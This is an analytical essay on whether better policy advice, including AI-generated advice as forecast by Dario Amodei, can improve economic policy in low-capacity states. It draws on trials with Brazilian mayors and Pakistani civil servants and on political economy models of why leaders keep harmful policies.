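# Can better advice fix bad policy in low-capacity states?

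## The claim about AI and the steps from advice to results

Policy advice is information, analysis or recommendations that someone offers to the people who decide or run policy, without having power over them. Governments of poor countries have received it for decades from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), aid agencies and universities. Economists disagree about how much it can do because they disagree about why governments have bad policy. Some think ministers and officials often lack the information and analysis to choose well. Others think leaders know what would help but have political reasons not to do it, or that governments adopt sensible policies but cannot carry them out. This disagreement now matters for AI because some of the people who build it expect it to speed up development partly by giving governments better economic advice.

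### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made that case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). The essay considers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run in millions of copies. His precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. He credits human planners who pulled "a few key levers", such as promoting exports, and finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match or beat their record. He sketches a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth across the developing world, with half coming from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technology, including health technology.

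The half of the growth that depends on decisions would add a lot to incomes. Amodei puts income per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a year. Ten years of growth at 20% would raise that to roughly $12,400, while ten years at 10% would raise it to about $5,200. Population growth would lower both figures. The other half, from the spread of technology, depends less on ministers. Amodei points out that mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets.

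He hedges the forecast heavily. He calls himself an "informed amateur" in development economics, and he is less confident that AI can raise growth than that it can invent technologies, because an economy is complicated and full of what he calls constraints from humans. Corruption deepens poverty and poverty breeds more corruption, so any AI-driven plan has to deal with both, as well as with weak institutions. He considers it an important open question how to get governments to adopt the advice while respecting their right to decide for themselves. He also does not think governments will, or should, turn their economic policy over to an AI, so despite the phrase "AI finance ministers," AI would advise human ministers.

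Amodei's essay also offers a good way to test its own forecast, which is to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Extra intelligence helps a great deal where intelligence is scarce and very little where something else is, just as extra pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. The other limits he lists include the behaviour of governments, though he expects intelligence to find ways around many of them in time. As evidence that intelligence helps development, he notes that many countries have gone from poor to rich through decisions that clearly benefited from it. But even if East Asia's planners chose cleverly, planners elsewhere may have failed for other reasons. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, credits the success of South Korea and Taiwan to a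 rare kind of official, who worked closely with business without being captured by it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the forecast as 10–20% sustained annual growth and worried that wealth could concentrate in Silicon Valley and leave other places behind. The next month, at a summit in India, he wondered whether growth there could reach 20 or 25%, according to Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026). He conceded that the number "sounds absurd", but cited India's technical talent, its eagerness to adopt AI and its room to catch up. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what developing countries could hope for once their cheap labour no longer attracts investment, Amodei named data centres in Africa, AI-driven drug companies and some philanthropy, but did not mention advice to governments.

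### Capability and binding constraints

The countries at issue are mostly low-capacity states, whose governments often cannot carry out their own laws, budgets and programmes as written. They lack state capability, the ability of public organisations to get their staff to do what a policy requires. Capability is different from having the staff, money and rules, which Andrews and Samji (2026) call capacity in *Making Problem-Driven Governance Possible*. *Development as Capability Building Foundation for Problem Driven Change* (2026) gives the example of two countries that adopt the same budget law, after which only one manages its public finances well.

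International mail offers a cleaner comparison, because nearly every country has signed a convention that requires its post office to return undeliverable foreign letters within thirty days. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers mailed ten deliberately misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within ninety days. Twenty-five countries returned none in that time, and the poorest quarter of countries returned fewer than one in ten on average. Better advice could not have improved the policy, because the countries already had the same one. Using three international ratings of government performance, the book classes 49 of 102 developing countries as having weak or very weak capability in 2012.

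Carrying out a mistaken policy well does not help either. The same book imagines a society that believes the sun will rise only if somebody turns a crank during the night, and so sets up an elite agency to turn it. The agency never misses a night, but it has no effect on the sun. The book therefore argues that capability takes more than obedience, because officials must also act on a workable understanding of what causes what. Better advice could save the crank agency a great deal of wasted effort, but it could not help a post office that ignores a rule it has already accepted.

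Most governments fall somewhere between, with several problems at once, and must choose which to fix. A binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would improve results most, with the others still in place. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) sets out a method for finding it in an economy. The analyst starts by asking why investment and growth are low. Investment may earn poor returns, investors may be unable to keep the returns they earn, or finance may cost too much. Each answer leads to narrower questions. Poor returns, for instance, may come from a shortage of skills and roads or poor access to foreign technology, while investors may be unable to keep what they earn because of high taxes or weak property rights.

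Hausmann and colleagues argue against a long list of worthy reforms because reforms interact. Suppose a country has tariffs on both cloth and shirts. Cutting only the cloth tariff brings a direct gain, but it also makes the protected shirt industry more profitable, drawing more resources into an industry that already uses too many. The resulting loss can exceed the direct gain. They use a multiplier, λ, to measure the direct benefit of slightly reducing each distortion. The total effect is that benefit plus or minus the effects on every other distortion. Since analysts can rarely estimate those other effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues recommend starting with the distortions that have the largest λ. Governments also have too little administrative and political strength to pursue a hundred reforms effectively.

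This strongly supports the case for better advice. A well-meaning government can receive many recommendations and still not know which of them matters. Picking the right one is an analytical problem, and AI might do it better than the economists of 2005 could. But Mercer-Blackman, in *Constraints to growth*, a newspaper column on the method's use by the Asian Development Bank and similar lenders, complained that it seldom yields priorities in practice, because analysts can show that almost any problem is a major constraint in some context.

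### Four steps from advice to a gain

The idea of a binding constraint applies as well to the route by which advice turns into results. Four things have to happen. Someone puts a better option before the person who decides, that person believes it is better, the person chooses it, and officials carry it out. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances of the first three, each on condition that the step before it has happened, and let *d* be the share of the possible gain that survives delivery. If *G* is the gain when everything goes well, then

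expected gain = *a* × *b* × *c* × *d* × *G*.

In this invented example, a ministry is reviewing a costly subsidy. A better design reaches the minister four times in ten (*a* = 0.4), and the minister believes the analysis in seven of ten such cases (*b* = 0.7). Powerful people profit from the current design, so a convinced minister acts only three times in ten (*c* = 0.3). Local offices then deliver 40% of the possible benefit (*d* = 0.4). The table shows how the expected gain changes when different steps improve.

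| Invented case | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Share of *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 3% |
| Perfect advice, same politics and delivery | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Same advice, perfect politics and delivery | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 28% |

Perfect advice more than triples the gain, a large improvement for something that may cost little, but this state would still miss 88% of *G*. Fixing only the politics would achieve 11% of *G*, nearly as much as perfect advice.

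The ranking depends entirely on the numbers, and someone who believes in advice would choose different ones. If *a* is 0.1, *b* and *c* are 0.5 each, and *d* is 0.6, the state starts at 1.5% of *G*. Perfect advice raises that to 30%, while perfect politics and delivery with the old advice raise it to only 5%. Amodei's forecast would be right only if many poor countries look more like this second state, or if AI finds options so much better than the present ones that *G* itself grows. A larger *G* would help every country, but it would still pass through the same four steps. If *G* doubles in the first example, the state still gets only about 3% of the new amount.

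Because the steps multiply, good advice also helps governments more when they already work well. If the state in the table had the same poor advice but *c* and *d* were 0.8, perfect advice would raise its gain from 18% of *G* to 64%, an increase of 46 points, compared with fewer than nine for the original state. If this is roughly right, a free and excellent AI adviser available to every government would help the capable ones most and could widen the gap between countries. Rethink Priorities raises a similar concern on different grounds. In its report, it finds AI most promising where the obstacle is missing information, and warns that the constraints AI most clearly relaxes may not be the ones that hold poor countries back.

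Andrews and Samji apply the same multiplying logic inside the government. They describe the capability to solve problems as a "multiplicative combination" of seven foundations, including know-how, motivation and permission to change things. On that view, training officials achieves little if they have no permission to act. The evidence is thin. It comes from two workshops on public finance reform in Mozambique in 2009, which the lead author both ran and later coded.

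The formula understates what advice can do because it treats *c* and *d* as fixed for a country, when they also depend on which option the adviser recommends. An adviser who understands the minister's coalition and the state of the local offices can look for a reform that offends fewer powerful people and needs fewer skilled staff. Suppose such a reform would bring only half of *G* if all went well, but raises *c* to 0.6 and *d* to 0.8. With the original *a* and *b*, the state gets about 7% of the old *G*, twice what it got before. With perfect advice it gets 24%, twice the ceiling in the table. Amodei may have something like this in mind when he writes of targeted interventions that get around human constraints. This is hard because the adviser needs to know things that officials seldom write down, such as who would block a reform and which offices function.

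### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can test these explanations by trying out advice on governments, as some have done with mayors and civil servants. A randomized trial assigns people or places to a programme by lottery, so researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. The effect of the offer compares everyone who was offered the programme with everyone who was not. It is usually smaller than the effect of taking part, because some people decline. For example, if half the mayors invited to a briefing attend, and the invitation raises adoption of a policy by 6 percentage points, then attending raised adoption by 12 points among those who went, provided the invitation had no effect on the others. The effect of the offer is often more useful for judging advice, because ministers can ignore their advisers and the effect of taking part leaves out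 those who do.

If the main obstacle is information, a trial that gives officials good evidence should change their beliefs, then their decisions, and then results. The effects should be largest where officials were most mistaken at the start. It should also matter little whether the better policy hurts the minister's allies.

If politics were the obstacle instead, officials might read the evidence, accept it and carry on as before, unless they had nothing to lose from the better policy. Their decisions would change when their incentives changed, for instance when voters learned something or an election approached, even if the officials themselves learned nothing new.

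Where implementation is the obstacle, evidence may well persuade the ministry to issue a new rule, and a researcher who looks only at the decision records a success. But a year later, staff in clinics or tax offices are still doing what they always did. Money, supervision or simpler procedures would then improve results without any change in the policy.

A trial therefore has to measure more than one step. If researchers measure only adoption, they cannot tell a government that lacked information from one that adopts policies easily but delivers few of them. If they measure only final results and find none, they cannot tell whether the policy was wrong or nobody carried it out. *Building State Capability* describes this confusion as common in evaluations of public policy. The explanations can also all be partly true of the same government, or each can be true of a different ministry within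 it.

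## Trials that gave research evidence to policymakers

Several teams of economists have given research findings to officials and recorded what happened next. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these trials, conducted in Brazil with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association to which more than 80% of the country's 5,570 municipalities belong. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and have wide power over primary schools, preventive health care and local taxes, so persuading one mayor may change what a whole municipal government does. Hjort and colleagues ran one experiment on what officials believe and another on what their municipalities do.

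### What officials did with a study's result

The beliefs experiment covered 764 officials from 579 municipalities. Almost half were mayors, and most of the others were local legislators or heads of municipal departments. They took part on tablets during breaks at the association's conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The average guess was 0.42 standard deviations. For comparison, an extra year of high school in Brazil raises test scores by about 0.2 standard deviations.

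Each official could then buy the result of one of four randomized trials of such programmes, which the computer picked at random. They had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to spend. The official named the highest price they would pay, the computer drew a price, and anyone who had bid enough got the result at the drawn price. Bidding low gained them nothing, because the bid affected only whether they bought the result, not the price. The average bid was 45 tickets. Hjort and colleagues had sold gift cards to some participants in the same way and estimated from this that a ticket was worth about $0.80. The average official therefore offered about US$36 for one study's result, or between 0.4% and 0.9% of a mayor's monthly wage. Only 1% bid nothing. The drawn price was usually zero, so 80 to 90% of participants saw the result whatever they had bid.

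The table shows the four trials and how the average official's belief changed after seeing the first one. At some conferences the researchers showed the Michigan and Jamaica results measured much later in life, which were smaller.

| Trial | Participants | Effect shown (standard deviations) | Average belief afterwards | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 130 | 0.91 or 0.38 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
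| Michigan | 123 | 0.87 or 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.08 |
| Colombia | 1,420 | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |
| United States | 4,667 | 0.15 or 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.07 |

Hjort and colleagues describe these changes with a weighted average. If an official expects an effect of *P* and learns that a study found *S*, the new belief is (1 − π)*P* + π*S*, where π is the weight on the study. π averaged about one third. With that weight, an official who expected 0.42 and saw the Colombian result of 0.26 would then expect 0.37. Officials gave the second study 30% less weight than the first, which makes sense if the first had already made them surer of their view.

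An ideal reasoner would give a study a weight π such that π/(1 − π) equals the variance of their prior belief divided by the variance of the study's estimate. The variance of an estimate falls in proportion to the number of participants, so this ratio should be ten times as high for a trial ten times as large. Officials did put more weight on larger trials, but the increase was much smaller than this. The Colombian trial was 11 times the size of the Jamaican one, but its ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The trial across the United States was 38 times the size of the one in Michigan, and its ratio was 5.4 times as high.

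This looks like the common mistake of neglecting sample size, which is how Hjort and colleagues interpret it, but part of it may be sensible. Their calculation assumes that chance error is the only reason to doubt a study, while a Brazilian mayor also has to consider whether a Colombian programme would work the same way at home. A larger Colombian trial would not settle that. However, the officials did not seem to worry much about this, since they paid no more for results from Colombia and Jamaica than for American ones and gave them no more weight.

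Officials' responses varied a lot around the averages. About 28% did not change their belief at all, 15% moved away from the study's result, 13% overshot it, and 43% moved part of the way towards it. Some of this variation comes from the answer scale, which allowed only steps of 0.1, so a small change in belief could appear as no change or as a large one.

At the end, officials could bid from a fresh budget of tickets for practical advice on how to set up such a programme. The July 2020 draft of *How Research Affects Policy* reports an average bid of about 60 tickets, a third more than officials had offered for a study's result. The comparison is rough because everyone bid on the practical advice last, but it fits the idea that officials who know what works still want to know how to do it. Officials who had come to expect a larger effect from the programme also bid more, by about four tickets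 for each extra 0.1 standard deviations.

### An invitation to hear about tax letters

Because a change of belief recorded on a tablet may not last, the second experiment followed municipalities for more than a year. In October and November 2016 the association held a convention in Brasília for mayors about to start a four-year term. The sample was the 1,818 attending mayors from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people. Of these, 881 chosen by lottery received an invitation by email and text message to an extra 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue, and the other 937 did not.

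A Brazilian instructor explained what an impact evaluation is and summarised trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had raised compliance, with a main estimate of 12%. The instructor recommended that the letters state the deadline, mention fines and audits, and tell people that most of their neighbours pay on time. Mayors took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group each mayor had been in telephoned mayors and tax officials. They reached at least one person in 81% of the municipalities, and this rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

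Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended the session. Among uninvited municipalities, 32% were using some form of tax reminder when interviewers called. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. The estimated effect was similar whether interviewers asked mayors (11 points) or tax officials (10 points), so it is less likely to have come from mayors telling interviewers what they wanted to hear. In uninvited municipalities, though, 37% of mayors said their town used reminders, compared with 28% of tax officials.

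The effect of the invitation is smaller, because it also counts the mayors who stayed away. Multiplying the 37.9% attendance rate by 10.3 points gives 3.9 points. The appendix of the 2020 draft reports 4.0, with a standard error of 2.1, so the plausible range is roughly 0 to 8 points. The estimate amounts to about 35 extra municipalities using reminders in the invited group. The estimate for attending is equally uncertain, with a range of about 0 to 21 points, so the true effect could easily be 3 or 17 points rather than the widely cited 10.

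Most mayors who heard the evidence still did not use reminders. If those who attended would otherwise have used them at the same rate as the uninvited, then about 42% were using them afterwards and 58%, or roughly 194 of the 334 who came, were not. On that assumption, the session persuaded about 15% of the attendees who would not otherwise have used reminders. The true figures could be a little different, because the mayors who came were younger and better educated than those who stayed away.

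The mayors probably responded to the evidence itself rather than to a reminder that taxes matter. Among uninvited municipalities, 11% sent letters telling taxpayers that most people pay on time, and attending the session added about 10 percentage points, nearly doubling that share. The session had no effect on another common tax policy, financial incentives for paying on time, which 60% of the uninvited municipalities already used. A general interest in tax collection is unlikely to have led municipalities to add that specific message to their letters.

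The briefing also changed beliefs, but only modestly. When asked how much reminders raise compliance, people in uninvited municipalities gave answers that differed from the briefing's figure of 12% by about 7 points on average. Attending the briefing reduced this error by 1.4 points. The error fell about as much among tax officials as among mayors, so mayors must have passed on what they had learned, or at least the printed summary.

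Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the evidence from that of the recommendation. Mayors might have adopted the letters just as often if a trusted speaker had recommended them without presenting any numbers. This matters a lot to people who want governments to use research, but less to people asking whether advice helps, because a recommendation without evidence is still advice.

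The trial covers three of the four steps between advice and results. It shows that a better option reached the mayors, that some of them believed it, and that some of those acted. It does not show what happened to tax revenue, because the researchers could not observe compliance in the administrative records. Local taxes made up about 6% of revenue in the sampled municipalities, so if the letters raised local tax revenue by the full 12%, a town would gain roughly 0.7% of its budget. That would be a small gain for the town, though a good return on the cost of postage.

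The trial also provides little evidence on whether re-election incentives matter. Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt as those who could, but the difference in adoption has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction.

### Why reminder letters are an easy case

Hjort and colleagues chose the letters partly because they cost little, are easy to send and don't antagonize anyone powerful. They concede that the policy is therefore probably more responsive to new information than most, and that a costlier or more contentious one might change less readily. The setting also helped. Mayors had said in focus groups before the study that they wanted more revenue, and Brazil's local governments were in a fiscal crisis. More than 90% of municipalities already collected their own taxes, so they had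 someone to send the letters. The invitation came from the mayors' own association together with Columbia and Harvard, and it reached the mayors just before they took office.

Almost everything needed for the last two of the four steps was already in place, yet the 45-minute session on the evidence persuaded only about 15% of the mayors it could have persuaded. A similar session would probably have less effect on a reform that takes money from a minister's supporters or needs several hundred trained inspectors, because such a reform faces much larger obstacles.

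A reasonable reply is that the trial tested only a small amount of advice, and that more advice, perhaps from an AI assistant, would do more. The session was short and nobody followed it up, yet its effect was still there a year or two later, and each extra municipality cost very little. When mayors asked whether text messages would work as well as letters, or whether discounts and lotteries would encourage people to pay on time, the researchers avoided giving confident answers because the evidence did not support them. A permanent adviser could come back with an answer the next week and help draft the letter.

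Hjort and colleagues suggest that mayors did not already know the evidence because officials do not know where to find research, face a language barrier and find academic writing hard to interpret. If so, these obstacles would cost little to remove. Officials' willingness to pay in the first experiment supports this explanation, since almost all of them wanted the information but few had looked for it.

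### Econometrics lessons for civil servants in Pakistan

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) tried to change how Pakistani officials judge evidence in general. The trainees were deputy ministers, who in Pakistan are civil servants, not politicians. Their work can include advising the president, the prime minister and the cabinet. They win their posts through a competitive exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year, and the trial covered nearly everyone who entered service in a single year.

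The trainees appear to have been new civil servants, although Markus Goldstein's account of the trial in the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes them as well into their careers. The training took place during the academy's Common Training Program, which gLOCAL Evaluation Week's *Getting Real About Evidence* describes as a course for newly inducted civil servants. *Altruism in governance* (2024), which reports a related trial by the same three economists, calls its trainees "junior deputy ministers". So the trial is evidence about people who may be powerful in twenty years' time.

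Each trainee chose a high or a low chance of receiving *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction by Joshua Angrist and Steve Pischke to the methods economists use to tell causation from correlation. The alternative was *Mindsight*, a self-help book by Daniel Siegel. A lottery then assigned the books. Because the researchers knew each trainee's choice, they could compare trainees who had shown the same interest in econometrics but had been assigned different books by chance.

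The book was the start of a demanding course. Trainees summarised every chapter, wrote an essay on how they would use the ideas at work, watched lectures by their book's author and discussed them online. Trainees who wrote the best essays won vouchers and commemorative shields. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, which help determine later postings.

Four to six months afterwards, the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher than the self-help group in the academy's research methods and public policy assessments. These are large effects for a training course. The researchers had not asked for the assessments, so trainees had no reason to write answers to please them. But a course on research methods should raise marks in research methods, and higher marks do not necessarily lead to better policy. The econometrics group also rated the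 importance of quantitative evidence 1.5 points higher on a five-point scale, where the self-help group averaged 2.7. Their view of qualitative evidence did not change. They said they would spend 300% more public money on randomized trials and 50% less on studies that show only correlations.

The researchers then asked the officials to choose between two policies the government was considering, deworming pupils and building computer labs in schools. The officials chose, read a summary of a trial which had found that deworming raised people's incomes by 13% years later, and chose again. In the econometrics group, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The change came only from officials who had expected a smaller benefit, as it should if they were responding to the evidence. Those who had read the self-help book did not respond to the evidence, and some moved further from it.

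To keep trainees from guessing which answer they wanted, the researchers had told everyone beforehand that computing was important for the twenty-first-century economy. This may not have been enough, because trainees who had spent weeks earning marks for praising randomized trials could probably work out which answer was expected. Specialists have also argued for years about how much mass deworming achieves, so a move from 40% to 80% based on one summary shows that officials had become responsive to trials, but not that they had become good at judging them.

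Unlike the untrained Pakistani officials, the Brazilian officials moved a third of the way to a study's result without any training. Part of this gap may come from how the officials were asked. The Brazilians answered on a scale, while the Pakistanis chose between two policies, and a belief can change quite a lot without reversing a choice.

The findings on real decisions came later, and their wording changed between versions. Mehmood (2022) wrote in a conference abstract that, a year after the training, the officials were twice as likely to choose policies backed by randomized trials and had tripled the funding for them. In the project's most recent slides, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) report more cautiously that trained officials recommended funding for such policies twice as often and recommended three times as much money. The data come from budget recommendations in the officials'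 external audit reports. Of the 213 eligible officials, 190 took part.

Making a recommendation is part of an official's job and has consequences for the official, so this is better evidence than a staged choice. But it does not show whether anyone senior accepted the recommendation, whether the treasury released the money or whether any child received a tablet. The training also had no effect on policies for which the researchers had provided no trial evidence. It seems to have made officials use evidence they were given, but there is no sign that they looked for more.

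Mehmood and colleagues have run a second trial that could go further. They gave the econometrics training to half of a group of 230 tax officers in Pakistan, and tracked both the officers' use of tax reminder letters and the tax they collected. By January 2023 the researchers had the data but had not yet analysed it. In mid-2026 Mehmood's website listed neither trial among his publications and papers under revision.

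### How officials weigh a study against what they already think

The Pakistani course was based on the assumption that officials judge evidence poorly. Other experiments provide some support for this, though their participants were mostly professionals in aid agencies and rich-country governments.

Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, in *How Do Policymakers Update?* (2020), showed hypothetical studies to participants at a World Bank workshop on impact evaluation. Hjort and colleagues report that the median participant gave a new study a weight of about a half, higher than the Brazilian average, and that a substantial share did not change their views at all. Participants also paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is, and responded more to good news about a programme than to bad news.

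Giving good news more weight than bad news could do damage even when every study is honest. Suppose half the studies of a programme find that it raises school attendance by 9 points and the other half find 1 point, for an average of 5. If an official gives good news a weight of 0.5 and bad news a weight of 0.3, the official's belief will drift to about 6 over many studies, and more evidence will not correct it. However good the advice, such an official would be quicker to start programmes than to close the ones that fail.

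The Brazilian officials showed no clear sign of the same optimism. They also did not favour results that confirmed their existing beliefs, and if anything gave those results slightly less weight. However, the Brazilian estimates are imprecise, especially for the large trials, and do not rule out a fair amount of optimism.

Political views may distort judgement more than optimism does. In *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019), Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and the British government's aid department. Staff read the numbers in a puzzle less accurately when it was about a subject on which they had political views, such as minimum wages, than when the same kind of puzzle was about a skin cream. Their employers expected them to be impartial about evidence, and many were good with numbers. Discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of the errors.

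Officials changed their minds fairly readily about early childhood education in Brazil and deworming in Pakistan, perhaps because these subjects were less contentious than the minimum wage. Many other economic policy questions are contentious too.

Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell, in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), found that officials in American government agencies gave too little weight to how many people a programme would reach or how long its effects would last when judging its value. The officials did better when they saw two programmes side by side, or when the researchers restated the total cost as a cost per person per year. This suggests that some of the value of advice lies in how clearly an adviser presents the facts, which may be inexpensive to improve.

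In another experiment, Vivalt, Coville and Sampada KC asked participants at development workshops to choose between programmes that differed in their estimated effects and in who supported them. Policymakers would accept a programme with a smaller estimated effect if a local expert recommended it. Researchers tended to care more about how rigorous a study was, and policymakers more about whether it applied to their own country.

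The policymakers' preference for local experts may be reasonable rather than another bias. A minister in Nepal may learn little from even an excellent trial in Kenya about whether Nepali schools can run the programme, while a local expert may know which districts have teachers. The experiment could not measure how often local experts are right, so it cannot show whether the preference is wise. The preference still limits what outside advice can do, since an adviser with the best global evidence may lose the argument to somebody who knows the place.

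### Cities that had run the trials themselves

If lack of evidence were the main obstacle, governments that had produced their own evidence should nearly always act on it. To test this, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomized trials in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024). Thirty American cities had run the trials with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to government communications, such as the wording of a letter about an unpaid bill. The researchers checked whether the cities were using the versions they had tested years earlier.

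The cities were still using the messages in 27% of cases. City staff had tried each message on their own residents, so they didn't have to worry about whether a result from somewhere like Jamaica would apply. Most of the messages were also cheap to continue.

The strongest predictor of whether a city kept the new version was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. Cities adopted the tested version in 67% of those cases, but in only 12% of the cases where the trial had introduced a new message. The strength of the trial's evidence did little to predict adoption, and neither did most features of the city. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this pattern to organisational inertia. When a department already posts a letter every month, the improved wording goes into the template and stays there. A new letter needs a budget and someone responsible for it, and cities tend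 to drop it when the trial ends or the person who cared about it leaves.

In the Brazilian trial, about a third of the uninvited municipalities already sent some sort of reminder, and many others must have been sending tax bills to which they could add a sentence. The letters were cheap, and they probably also fitted into work the tax office already did. An adviser who knows this can recommend changes to existing forms and routines and expect them to last longer than new programmes. But a poor country's largest gains may require its government to do things it has never done.

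American cities are also more capable than most governments in poor countries, so it is hard to say how the results would differ there. A weaker administration might be even slower to adopt its own findings, but it might also have more bad letters to improve.

### How little has been tested

A good part of what researchers know comes from these trials. In a systematic review published in May 2025, Nduku and co-authors found only 18 studies of efforts to get policymakers to use evidence that estimated what would have happened without the effort. Few of the 18 had a low risk of bias, and there was little on economic policy.

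The lack of trials on economic policy is a problem for Amodei's forecast about finance ministers and central bankers, because reminder letters and deworming are different kinds of decisions. A town can copy a reminder letter from Peru, but a minister choosing an exchange rate has no comparable trial to draw on. Such trials would also be hard to run. Researchers can randomly assign 1,818 mayors, but a country has only one finance minister, and few governments would let a lottery decide whether that person gets good advice.

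New trials are under way, but not all of them will show whether giving officials evidence changes what the government does. The BRIDGE trial in Uganda, which involves 240 senior officials and runs until 2027, is instead comparing ways of presenting evidence. It should show which format officials find most useful.

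## Why leaders keep policies they know to be harmful

Sending reminder letters did Brazil's mayors almost no political harm. Many of the policies that keep countries poor are harder to change, because powerful people gain from them. Economists who stress politics argue that leaders often knowingly accept the damage in order to stay in office.

### Cheap crops and loyal cities

The classic version of this argument concerns African farming. After independence, many African governments inherited a marketing board from the colonial power, a state agency that bought all of a country's export crops. Colonial governments had often created the boards to keep crop prices steady, but Robert Bates explains in *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981) that the new governments soon used them to raise money. The boards paid farmers less than the world price, and governments spent the difference on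 industry and cities. In Sierra Leone the board sometimes paid as little as 40% of the world price.

Governments could have won farmers over by paying higher prices, but that would have helped their opponents too, whereas a licence or a local project can go to supporters alone. Bates argues that governments controlled the countryside by promising such benefits, giving them to people who cooperated and taking them away from people who protested. In 1978 he asked a rich Ghanaian cocoa farmer why he did not organise his colleagues to demand better prices. The farmer took from his strongbox his vehicle licences, his import permits for spare parts and the titles to his property. He had done well under the system and had much to lose by opposing it.

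Ignorance may explain part of the same history. In the 1950s and 1960s, many economists believed that poor farmers would grow about the same amount whatever price they received. An official who believed this would have seen low crop prices as a fairly harmless tax. In *When Ideas Trump Interests* (2013), the economist Dani Rodrik writes that policies became friendlier to markets as research showed that poor farmers respond to prices as much as rich ones do. Ignorance better explains why governments adopted the policies than why they kept them after the damage had become plain.

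Ghana's experience suggests that a leader who ends harmful policies can lose power. Kofi Busia, who became prime minister in 1969, inherited cheap food for the cities, price controls and an overvalued currency. According to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in *Economics versus Politics* (2013), neither he nor his predecessors thought these policies were good economics; they used them to move resources to urban groups whose support they needed. In December 1971, facing an economic crisis and pressure from abroad, Busia signed an agreement with the IMF that included a 44% devaluation. Riots followed, and two weeks after the announcement the army overthrew him and immediately reversed the devaluation. The soldiers may have had other reasons to act, and one coup is weak evidence, but other African leaders could have taken it as a warning against similar reforms.

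### A leader's choice in numbers

A small model can separate the leaders whom information would move from those it would not. Suppose a leader gives each policy a score,

score = α × (public benefit) + (private or political benefit),

and picks the policy with the highest one. The weight α measures how much the leader cares about the public benefit. The private or political benefit includes bribes, but also votes, the loyalty of the army and the chance of staying in office. Keeping the present policy brings the public nothing and the leader 5. A reform would bring the leader nothing and the public 20, but the leader believes that the public would gain only 10.

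| α | Reform's score as believed | Reform's true score | Present policy's score | Choice before advice | Choice after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | keep | keep |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | keep | reform |
| 0.7 | 7 | 14 | 5 | reform | reform |

Perfect information changes the leader's choice only if α is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below 0.25, the leader rejects the reform even when they know exactly what it is worth. Above 0.5, the leader adopts it even when they underestimate its value.

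The range is wider when the leader is more mistaken. A leader who had never heard of the reform would not adopt it at any value of α, so good advice would persuade every such leader with α above 0.25. The range is also wider when the leader has less to lose. If the present policy were worth only 0.5 to the leader instead of 5, the lower limit would fall to 0.025, and information could persuade almost any leader. The reminder letters were probably a case like this. Busia's devaluation was the opposite, because he stood to lose his office.

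It is hard for outsiders to tell a minister who thinks a reform is worthless from one who doesn't care, because both keep the old policy and the indifferent one has good reason to claim ignorance. Leaders with a low α may even welcome better analysis, from economists or AI, and use it to find new favours to hand out.

### When an efficient reform strengthens the wrong people

The model assumes the public benefit of 20 is real. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that economists can get this number badly wrong by leaving out politics. A reform changes which groups are rich and organised, and those groups then influence later policies, whose effects can outweigh the original gain.

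They set this out with two periods. Society's welfare is *W*₁(*x*₁) today and *W*₂(*x*₂) tomorrow, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the policies in each period. An adviser who ignores politics recommends the *x*₁ that makes today's welfare as high as possible. But tomorrow's policy depends on who holds power then, so *x*₂ = ξ(*p*), where *p* measures how far power favours the dominant groups. Power in turn depends on today's policy, so *p* = π(*x*₁). The best policy today therefore satisfies

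*W*₁′(*x*₁) + *W*₂′(*x*₂) × ξ′(*p*) × π′(*x*₁) = 0.

The second term is how much today's policy affects tomorrow's welfare by changing the balance of power. It is zero if power doesn't affect policy or if today's policy doesn't affect power. A reform is most dangerous when it enriches people who already dominate or weakens the groups that restrain them. For example, economists often recommend limiting the power of trade unions to push up wages, but unions also helped to end military rule in Brazil and apartheid in South Africa.

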